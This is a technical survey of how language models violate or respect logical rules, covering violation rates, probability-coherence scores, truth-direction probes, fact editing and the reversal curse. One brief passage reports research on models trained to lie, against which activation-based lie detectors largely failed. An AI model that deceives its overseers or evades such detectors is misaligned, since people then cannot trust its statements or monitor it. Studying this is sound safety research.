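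A rule is applicable when the model accepts its condition, and the model violates it by rejecting the conclusion. The measure, which Kassner and colleagues took from earlier work, is

violation rate = violated rules ÷ applicable rules

Macaw's violation rate was 27.5%. In one violation, it accepted both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. It answered "yes" far too often. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false statements it accepted included "A poodle is a bathroom".

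The violation rate is the share of rule applications that a model violates, which can differ from the share of animals about which it contradicts itself. Suppose a model calls six animals mammals only, two both mammals and reptiles, and two neither. "If mammal, then not reptile" applies to eight animals, and "if reptile, then not mammal" applies to two, which makes ten applications. Each contradiction violates both rules, so the violation rate is 4 out of 10, although the model contradicts itself about only two of the ten animals.

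Kassner and colleagues then added a program that stores the model's answers and changes the ones that conflict most with the rest. This reduced the violation rate to about 4% and made the answers more accurate. Macaw's weights did not change, so the network itself was no more compliant than before. The program also introduced some errors. For example, Macaw had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the program reversed that answer because rats, like cats, have tails and catch mice.

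A model can avoid breaking exclusivity rules by answering "no" to everything. No rule then applies, and the violation rate is zero divided by zero. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found something close to this in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. For each of 204 logic problems, they asked whether the premises imply a statement and whether they imply its negation. The model's two "yes" probabilities summed to only 0.025 more than 1 on average, so by this measure it was the most coherent of the four models tested. But it committed to the statement or its negation in only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B did so in 79.4%, and its two probabilities added up to more than 1 on every problem. A low contradiction rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the model commits to an answer. Failing to commit isn't always an error, since premises can leave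 a statement undecided, and two "no" answers are then correct.

### Scoring probabilities against chance

ModelLog, the framework of Richardson and colleagues, uses a model's next-token probabilities rather than its yes-or-no answers, which don't show how close the model was to answering differently. One of the framework's true-or-false variables might stand for the model continuing "A pangolin is a" with "mammal", and another for it continuing with "reptile".

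ModelLog corrects for competition between acceptable continuations by multiplying a token's odds, p/(1 − p), by the effective number of plausible continuations. This number is e^H, where H is the entropy of the most likely tokens, which together hold most of the probability. SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". Multiplying the odds by 53 and converting back to a probability gives about 0.23. Richardson and colleagues report 0.58 for this example, which does not follow from their formula and figures.

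The next step, called weighted model counting, finds the probability that a formula is true. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual truth values in each combination the formula permits, then adds up the products. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are 0.7 for "mammal" and 0.4 for "reptile".

| Mammal | Reptile | Probability | Exactly one | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | forbidden | forbidden |
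| true | false | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | permitted | permitted |
| false | true | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | permitted | permitted |
| false | false | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | forbidden | permitted |
| **Total permitted** | | | **0.54** | **0.72** |

"Not both" has the higher total, but also the higher chance level, 0.75 compared with 0.50 for "exactly one". ModelLog's consistency score, ρ, is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

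ρ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

Here P is the formula's probability under the model and P₀ is its probability by chance. The same two predictions give ρ = (0.54 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.08 for "exactly one", slightly better than chance, and ρ = (0.72 − 0.75)/0.25 = −0.12 for "not both", slightly worse.

For probabilities p and q, the score for "exactly one" simplifies to (2p − 1)(1 − 2q), so it is positive only when one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. The score for "not both" simplifies to 1 − 4pq, which is positive whenever pq is below 0.25.

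| p | q | ρ for "exactly one" | ρ for "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.64 | −2.24 |

The third row matters most for exclusive categories. A model that doesn't recognise an animal might give both "mammal" and "reptile" a probability of 0.1. Although it is far from accepting both labels, it gets the same score under the "exactly one" constraint as a model that confidently accepts both.

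ModelLog uses "exactly one" for both of its exclusivity tests. This is wrong as a general rule about mammals and reptiles, because a frog is neither, but it can be defended for individual examples. One of the test's pairs is "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" and "A Golden Retriever is a reptile". The first statement is true, so a model with the right facts should accept exactly one of the two. But a low score could then come from not knowing the fact or from not respecting the exclusion.

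The score also depends on calibration, because "exactly one" means that only one of the two probabilities is above 0.5. The model passes the negation test if it gives "airplane" a probability of 0.58 after "A computer is not an" and near zero after "A computer is an", but fails if the first probability is 0.23.

### Twelve base models

Richardson and colleagues generated test examples from two databases of facts, WordNet and YAGO, and used a language model to remove unnatural or false ones. They tested 12 base models (models trained only to predict text) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of examples on which a model satisfied the formula better than chance.

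| Rule | Formula | Range over 12 models | Gemma 3, 270M | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | if A and B, then C | 35.2–81.0 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Implication | if A, then B | 45.2–82.8 | 79.7 | 45.2 |
| Negation | exactly one | 15.9–23.1 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Exclusive categories | exactly one | 48.7–68.2 | 48.7 | 54.7 |
| Exclusive places | exactly one | 9.1–31.5 | 18.5 | 23.8 |

No model passed on even a quarter of the negation examples, though probabilities chosen at random would pass about half the time. In the failed examples, the model gave a token a probability on the same side of 0.5 after a statement's opening words and after their negated form. The result hardly depends on calibration, since two other ways of estimating the number of plausible continuations also gave low scores for every model.

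The results for places, with pairs such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France", are less reliable. Gemma 3 12B passed on 23.8% of these examples with the standard calibration, but on 44.4% and 59.4% with the alternatives. Because the pass rate varies this much with the calibration method, it is weak evidence of how often the model accepts two locations for one city.

Surprisingly, larger models did worse on transitivity and implication. One example of an implication is that if a satsuma is a mandarin, then it is a fruit. After "Satsuma is a type of", the smallest Gemma model gave calibrated probabilities of 0.03 for "mandarin" and 0.76 for "fruit". It satisfied the implication almost perfectly (ρ = 0.97), mainly because its probability for "mandarin" was so low. The 12-billion-parameter model gave 0.62 for "mandarin" and 0.12 for "fruit", so it violated the implication and scored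 ρ = −1.17.

Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners, and this example supports their warning. The larger model has learned the more specific fact and predicts the more specific word, so "fruit" loses probability to "mandarin" although both are true. Calibration cannot correct this, because both words follow the same prompt and calibration multiplies their odds by the same number. Separate yes-or-no questions about "mandarin" and "fruit" would make the test more convincing.

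### Frontier and reasoning models

Most people use models that have been trained further than base models, and tests show that this training has not completely removed these failures. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. For example, "Is it true that cats are mammals?" became "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" In April 2026 they gave the questions to several models, which had to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

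GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The figure was 86.6% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 96.9% for o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning. Gu and Chen count a set of five as consistent only if every answer is correct, so five matching wrong answers would count as inconsistent. This explains very little of the gap, because GPT-5.4-mini got only 1.1% of the originals wrong. For at least 38.6% of the questions, it answered the original correctly and at least one reformulation incorrectly. Rewriting "if A, then B" as "if not B, then not A" caused far more errors than putting a question into the passive voice, which changes only the wording and rarely changed the answer.

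Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Answering "yes" to one question and "cannot be determined" to an equivalent one is a weaker failure than contradiction, because the two answers do not assert incompatible facts. Excluding the questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4's consistency with reasoning was 97.7%.

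*Hob-VL* (2026) reports a different side effect in a GLM model that works with images and text. With reasoning switched on, the model answered both questions of a pair correctly more often (45% of pairs, up from 39%), but it also gave conflicting answers almost twice as often (36%, up from 19%). A low conflict rate can mean that a model gives nearly every question the same answer. On another part of the test, the same model without reasoning answered "yes" to 98.6% of the questions and gave conflicting answers to only 1.67% of the pairs, but its accuracy was about 50%.

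Newer models are not always more consistent than older ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how often ten models, when asked to evaluate their own earlier answers, agreed with them. GPT-4o, released in 2024, and Gemini 3 both had close to perfect chance-corrected scores on several tests about concepts and their attributes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially worse on closely related tests.

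Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, told the model in the prompt that exactly one of three labels applies, so they didn't have to choose between "not both" and "exactly one". In most of their examples, the labels mark whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning switched off, "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" When they read the answers from the first token's probabilities, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, which satisfies "not both" but violates "exactly one". When they asked the model to write down its probabilities instead, the two answers fell on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 pairs. The weights were the same in both cases, so anyone reporting on a model's compliance has to say how they obtained the answers.

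Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a model built to return probabilities for decisions. In 32 pairs, it gave both answers probabilities on the same side of 0.5. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label could apply.

Probabilities need a different standard from yes-or-no answers. Under ModelLog's score, assigning 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails scores zero, although these are the right probabilities for a fair coin. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are incoherent exactly when someone could guarantee a profit by betting against them, using a set of bets called a Dutch book.

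Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this standard to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They divided a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, each in a separate session. Each event was one range or a combination of ranges. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two together, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the total by 0.0111 removes the conflict, so this set of forecasts scores 0.0111. In general, the score is the smallest limit on how far each forecast may move that still lets the whole set be made consistent. It also equals the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

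The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005, so none of the 15 models was fully coherent. An average of 0.002 means that a typical set of forecasts needs adjustments of about a fifth of a percentage point, which would be too small to matter for most purposes, but an average of 0.199 would be large enough to matter.

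Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the incoherence worse. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, it almost disappeared. The model can evidently forecast coherently when related questions appear in one prompt, but it doesn't reliably do so from its weights alone when they are asked separately.

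This is probably also why GPT-5 did so well in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win particular states in the 2020 election. The two probabilities for a state should add up to 1. GPT-5 was off by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for human participants. But it had access to its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so a state's first probability was always available when it gave the second. On later questions about combinations of states, when most of those early answers were no longer available, it rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8% of cases.

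### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a model finally passes a test without a single violation. Let p be the probability that it breaks the rule on an input drawn at random from some distribution. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true violation rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean test would be less than 5%. A clean test therefore gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

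After 1,000 tests with no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.3%. A service that answers ten million such questions a day could break the rule 30,000 times a day and still be within that bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests with no violations.

Many published tests contain far fewer independent questions than they appear to. GPT-5.4 answered all five versions of the question correctly in each of Gu and Chen's 50 sets on De Morgan's laws, which relate "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B". The five versions share their content, so they aren't independent. That makes n 50 instead of 250, and the bound on the failure rate is about 6%. This bound assumes that the 50 sets are independent samples of the questions that matter, but Gu and Chen generated them from templates. It also stops being valid if developers correct the failures found in a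 test and then rerun the same questions.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to the distribution of inputs tested, unless a further assumption is made. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that several models' answers could be logically coherent, but restricts the finding to "the specific input distributions evaluated". If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as it was in testing, the violation rate in use is at most ten times as high, so 1,000 tests without a violation would limit it to 3%. If some inputs could never have occurred in testing, there is no such limit. For example, a tester who draws animals only from the table network's own list will never find a violation, however many tests are run, but the network can still classify a pangolin, which is not on the list, as both a mammal and a reptile.

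## Consistency in activations and after editing weights

A model's answers can be consistent because the model links the facts, or because it stores each fact separately and correctly. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with two kinds of experiment. In one, they search the activations for a signal of truth that is consistent with logical relations. In the other, they change a single stored fact in the weights and check whether related facts change with it.

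### Looking for truth without labels

Several research groups have found that a linear probe can separate true from false statements in a language model's activations. The direction that separates them is called a truth direction. Finding one normally requires statements labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses a logical rule instead of labels.

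CCS starts from a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. Subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", is meant to remove the difference that the last word itself makes. A probe then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. Training minimises the average of

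(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize it. The second term is zero only when at least one probability is zero, which is the rule "not both". A probe that always outputs 0, like the silent network, would minimize this term. Both terms are zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0, which is the rule "exactly one".

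Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The method assumes that few features other than truth satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has a loss of zero, because its outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The theorem shows only that such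 probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to compute h from the activations, or training might not find a probe that does.

Their experiments show that training does find such probes. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its training runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite, CCS predicted Alice's opinion. A standard method that picks the direction of greatest variation, and uses no logical rule, made similar predictions. So CCS seems to find whatever is most prominent in the activations, and the logical rule seems to have little effect on the result.

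Adding more rules of probability would not fix this. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that "true and commonly believed" is just as coherent as "true", since its probability and the probability of its negation also add up to 1. They ran CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had mostly learned to detect the negation, which the subtraction was supposed to hide.

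Even if a CCS probe found truth, it would be poor evidence that the *model* respects negation, because the training loss pushes the probe to treat a statement and its negation consistently. Similarly, an Othello probe assigns one label per square because its output format requires it.

### From affirmative to negated statements

A fairer test leaves the rule out of the probe's training. The researcher trains the probe only on labeled affirmative statements, then tests it on negated ones. A probe that detects truth should give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" a low score.

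Levinstein and Herrmann's probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of their negations. A score below 50% means the probes tended to label true negations false and false ones true. A probe that measured how well "earth", "orbits" and "sun" go together, and ignored "not", would produce the same errors. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60% after the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data.

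Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the models are at fault and that simple probes are good enough. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested the probes on the negated versions.

| Models | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
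| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so 0.51 would count the same as 0.99.

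Their control experiment shows that an AUROC above 0.5 is a weak test. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, then trained and tested the four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the real model. This is good evidence that the truth direction comes from the model's training and not from the probe. But two of the four probes scored above 0.5 on a network that had learned nothing, so a count of topics above 0.5 can't show how well a direction transfers. The control didn't involve negation, so it isn't an exact baseline for the table. The zeros for Llama-2-7B are more informative, because guessing would have put about half the topics above 0.5. Failure on all six suggests reversed rankings like the ones Levinstein and Herrmann found.

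The result also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers. In layer 7, a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of sentence. The shares were equal in layer 12, and the second direction had the larger share in later layers.

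Bao and colleagues probed each model at one layer, layer 12 in Llama-2-7B. A probe deeper in that model might have transferred. But depth doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The best reading of the three studies is that some models compute a truth signal that takes "not" into account partway through their layers, and that older models may not compute one at all.

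A model may also have more than one truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question.

### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Every probe scored above 0.5 on every topic, with better results for "and" than for "or" on three of the six topics. A probe whose output was just the number of true statements in each pair would pass the same test, so these results don't establish that the model applies the two connectives.

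| True parts | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | false | true |
| 2 | 2 | true | true |

Every true "and" statement scores higher than every false one, and the same holds for "or", so the AUROC is 1 on both tests. However, the score does not change when "and" is replaced with "or". Ranking both kinds of sentence together would reveal this, because "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true and would have to score higher than the same sentence with "and", which is false.

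A probe that only measures how many parts of a statement are true should fail on some counting statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. With two cities, the statement is equivalent to joining two simple facts with "and", and probes trained on simple facts transferred to it. With five cities, having more true parts no longer makes the statement more likely to be true. A probe trained on the two-city lists reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city lists. The longer statements may be harder for other reasons too, and the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters. Still, the evidence for a general truth direction is weakest for claims of this kind, which include "exactly one of these is true".

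### Two positive claims that exclude each other

Even a probe that handles negation perfectly would give little evidence about a rule such as "nothing is both a mammal and a reptile". "A gecko is a mammal" and "A gecko is not a mammal" differ only in the word "not", and a model can learn once what "not" does and apply it to any sentence. No such word marks the conflict between "A gecko is a mammal" and "A gecko is a reptile", so the model needs a link between those two particular categories to exclude one statement on the basis of the other.

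A truth probe might well score the gecko sentences correctly, with "reptile" high and "mammal" low, but it would give the same scores for a model that had memorised the two facts separately, like the table network. A better experiment would use an invented animal. The researcher would tell the model that a "blicket" is a reptile, or push the activations in that direction, and see whether the score for "A blicket is a mammal" falls. It should fall further than the score for "A blicket is a pet", since a reptile can be a pet.

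CCS can't fill this gap. Burns and colleagues note that it works with any two mutually exclusive answers, so someone could run it on "mammal" and "reptile". But the method itself would then supply the exclusion. It would also require exactly one of the two to be true, which is too strong because an animal can be neither.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) comes closest to searching directly for forbidden combinations. It reports that a model's residual stream carries information about whether a sentence is coherent, and that this information predicts the model's own classification of the sentence, especially in layers 17 and 18. The paper warns against concluding that the model represents *impossibility*, partly because the signal could be a general response to violated expectations. A sentence about a reptile with fur might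 trigger such a response merely because it is unusual.

Bao and colleagues did not test whether their truth directions affect what the models say, though they cite earlier interventions by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that found a strong effect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make this kind of influence, which they call use, one of four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like. The others are accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

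Truth signals also become less reliable when a model is trained to say the opposite of what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 such models, using their written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Detectors based on activations had worked on models only prompted to lie, and worked better on more capable ones, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13.

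### How to edit one fact

Editing experiments avoid the problem of interpreting a probe, because the researcher changes the weights and then looks at the model's answers. A fact in this literature is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Paris to London.

ROME, one of the best-known editing methods, treats an MLP layer as a memory. A vector k standing for the subject, the key, goes into a weight matrix W, and a vector Wk with information about the subject comes out. To make the same key produce a new vector v*, the simplest edit is

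W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For another key q, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by (k·q)/(k·k). If q is at right angles to k, the output doesn't change, and if the ratio is 0.3, it shifts by 30% of v* − Wk. ROME's actual formula also accounts for how keys are typically distributed, to protect other facts, but the principle is the same.

Nothing in the formula refers to logic. Editing a model to say that London is the capital of France should also change what it says about the country where the French president works, and perhaps about whether London is still the capital of the United Kingdom. But the edit changes a fact stored under "London" only to the extent that the keys for "London" and "France" overlap, and with superposition they may overlap for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model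 Editing* (2024) likewise attributes the side effects of editing mainly to correlations in the model's internal space.

Later layers can still compute some consequences of an edit, depending on where the edit is made. If the edited layer writes a person's new mother into the residual stream, a later layer may retrieve the mother's other children. In the suppressor network, raising the bias of output A from −1 to 0 makes "mammal" fire for a lizard. The unit s stays at 0, so "reptile" fires too and the rule breaks. Changing the input instead, so that the lizard shows signs of a mammal, switches s on and "reptile" off. The network contains the rule in both cases, but only an edit made before the rule's mechanism triggers it. So when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be the cause.

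### What else changes

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to measure how editing one fact affects related facts. It contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Some questions check an edit's consequences. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling and share his mother. Other questions check that facts the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions for which the model knew the necessary facts before the edit.

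They compared ROME with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to make small local changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences that follow by a logical rule | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The edited fact combined with a fact about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
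| The edited fact reached from another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row covers facts the model already had right and only needed to keep, yet it lost more than 60% of them. The low scores for consequences may therefore come partly from general damage, not only from missing links. An analysis of ROME's failed answers also suggests this. In three models, the old answer survived in only 20.5% to 27% of the failures. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer.

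Larger models did better, and edits carried over almost perfectly when a question used another name for the same subject. On the other tests, Cohen and colleagues found that simply putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", usually worked better than changing weights. This beat ROME by 29 points on average for LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

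Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, found a similar mixture in much smaller models, with about 100 million parameters. After they corrected a model's wrong answer about a fact such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it judged a linked claim, such as "A viper has a brain", correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the editing method. With their own method, the figure before the edit was 58%, so the correction spread to some extent. After ten edits in a row, the range fell to between 49% and 61%.

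Edits also change answers they shouldn't, and similarity to the edited fact is evidently a better predictor of which answers change than logical connection is. On questions about people, Hase and colleagues' method changed 36% of the answers to randomly chosen questions and 52% of the answers about a different attribute of the same person, such as where they studied when the edit concerned an award.

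Hase and colleagues reversed each of 8,642 true-or-false judgments in turn and recorded which others changed. Each reversal changed about 1,100 other judgments on average, or 13% of the total, for 9.71 million changes in all. They could see no reason why particular statements were connected. If changing A changed B, and changing B changed C, then changing A changed C only 24% of the time. In a second set of 10,444 statements, the connections were sparser and this figure was 67%.

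These benchmarks provide more evidence about implication than about exclusion. RippleEdits uses sentence completion, so it never directly tests whether an edited model that names London as the capital of France will also agree that Paris is the capital. Hase and colleagues' data include claims that a fact rules out, but their scores combine these with claims that a fact supports.

It is also not always clear what should follow from a false fact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. They say that moving Rome to France should change the language spoken in Rome, but a reader could just as well imagine a French city where people speak Italian.

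More recent methods try to make edits spread correctly. ChainEdit, cited in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), propagates an edit along chains guided by logical rules. This may make the model more consistent, but if the method has to supply the rules, its success isn't evidence that the model already had them.

### Facts learned in one direction

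Ordinary training is a better test of whether new facts spread, because the training procedure, not the researcher, determines how each weight changes. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used it to test one of the simplest logical relations. If Uriah Hawthorne is *the* composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne.

They invented 30 such facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, keeping the same order, and trained GPT-3 on them.

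| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model with near-zero accuracy could still have learned something, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities. When they prompted the model with the description from a fact trained with the name first, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, nor did a larger dataset. Models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they were able to draw the inference but did not apply it to what they had stored in their weights.

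The evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child in only 33% of cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order its training data stated these facts, and the company may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, base models without such training showed the same gap.

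The result is less surprising given that the next-token loss has no term for the relation between two sentences. Learning to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" after the description need not change what the model outputs when given the name. People who learn a vocabulary list in one direction could presumably fail in the same way, but they would rarely fail completely.

The reversal curse isn't a general limit of neural networks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Changing how Llama was fine-tuned raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance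 on reversed questions. Backward training adds examples in which the name comes before the description, so the model can answer correctly in both directions without needing a rule that connects them.

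## Constraint checking inside networks trained on Sudoku and satisfiability

A direct way to test whether a network applies an exclusion rule is to change one fact in its activations and see whether it then rejects what the rule forbids. This is hard in a language model, which holds a vast number of facts in formats that researchers only partly know. It is easier in a small network trained on a logic puzzle, which has few facts and exact rules. Two studies, one on Sudoku and one on the satisfiability problem 2-SAT, have traced most of the path from input to answer in such networks.

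### A network that learned Sudoku from solutions

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells arranged in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes. Some digits are given as clues, and the solver fills in the rest so that each of these 27 groups contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Because each group has nine cells, filling the grid correctly only requires that no two cells in a group hold the same digit, which is a mutual exclusion constraint. A digit is a *candidate* for an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box.

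Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, generated with a conventional solving program. Each of the 729 possible placements, such as "5 in row 1, column 1", is a single token. Other tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess and backtracking from a failed guess. The loss was ordinary next-token cross-entropy, with no added penalty for breaking a rule. On 150,000 new puzzles, the network got 98.4% of the cells right and solved 97.5% of the grids completely.

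The network got the remaining 3,750 or so grids wrong. Each puzzle has only one solution, so a full grid that keeps the clues and repeats no digit in any row, column or box must be that solution. Every wrong grid therefore has a repeated digit, a changed clue or an empty cell. Unless the network left all of them unfinished, it sometimes breaks the rules of Sudoku.

### Facts about rows, columns and boxes

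Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the token that marks the end of the clues.

| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Is digit d a candidate for this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is digit d in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The 243 group probes, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, are perfectly accurate from the middle layers of the Sudoku network onwards. The probes for individual cells never exceed 80% accuracy, although they do much better than the 11% expected from random guessing. Earlier work on Othello had recovered the contents of each square, which suggested that a Sudoku network would also store its board cell by cell.

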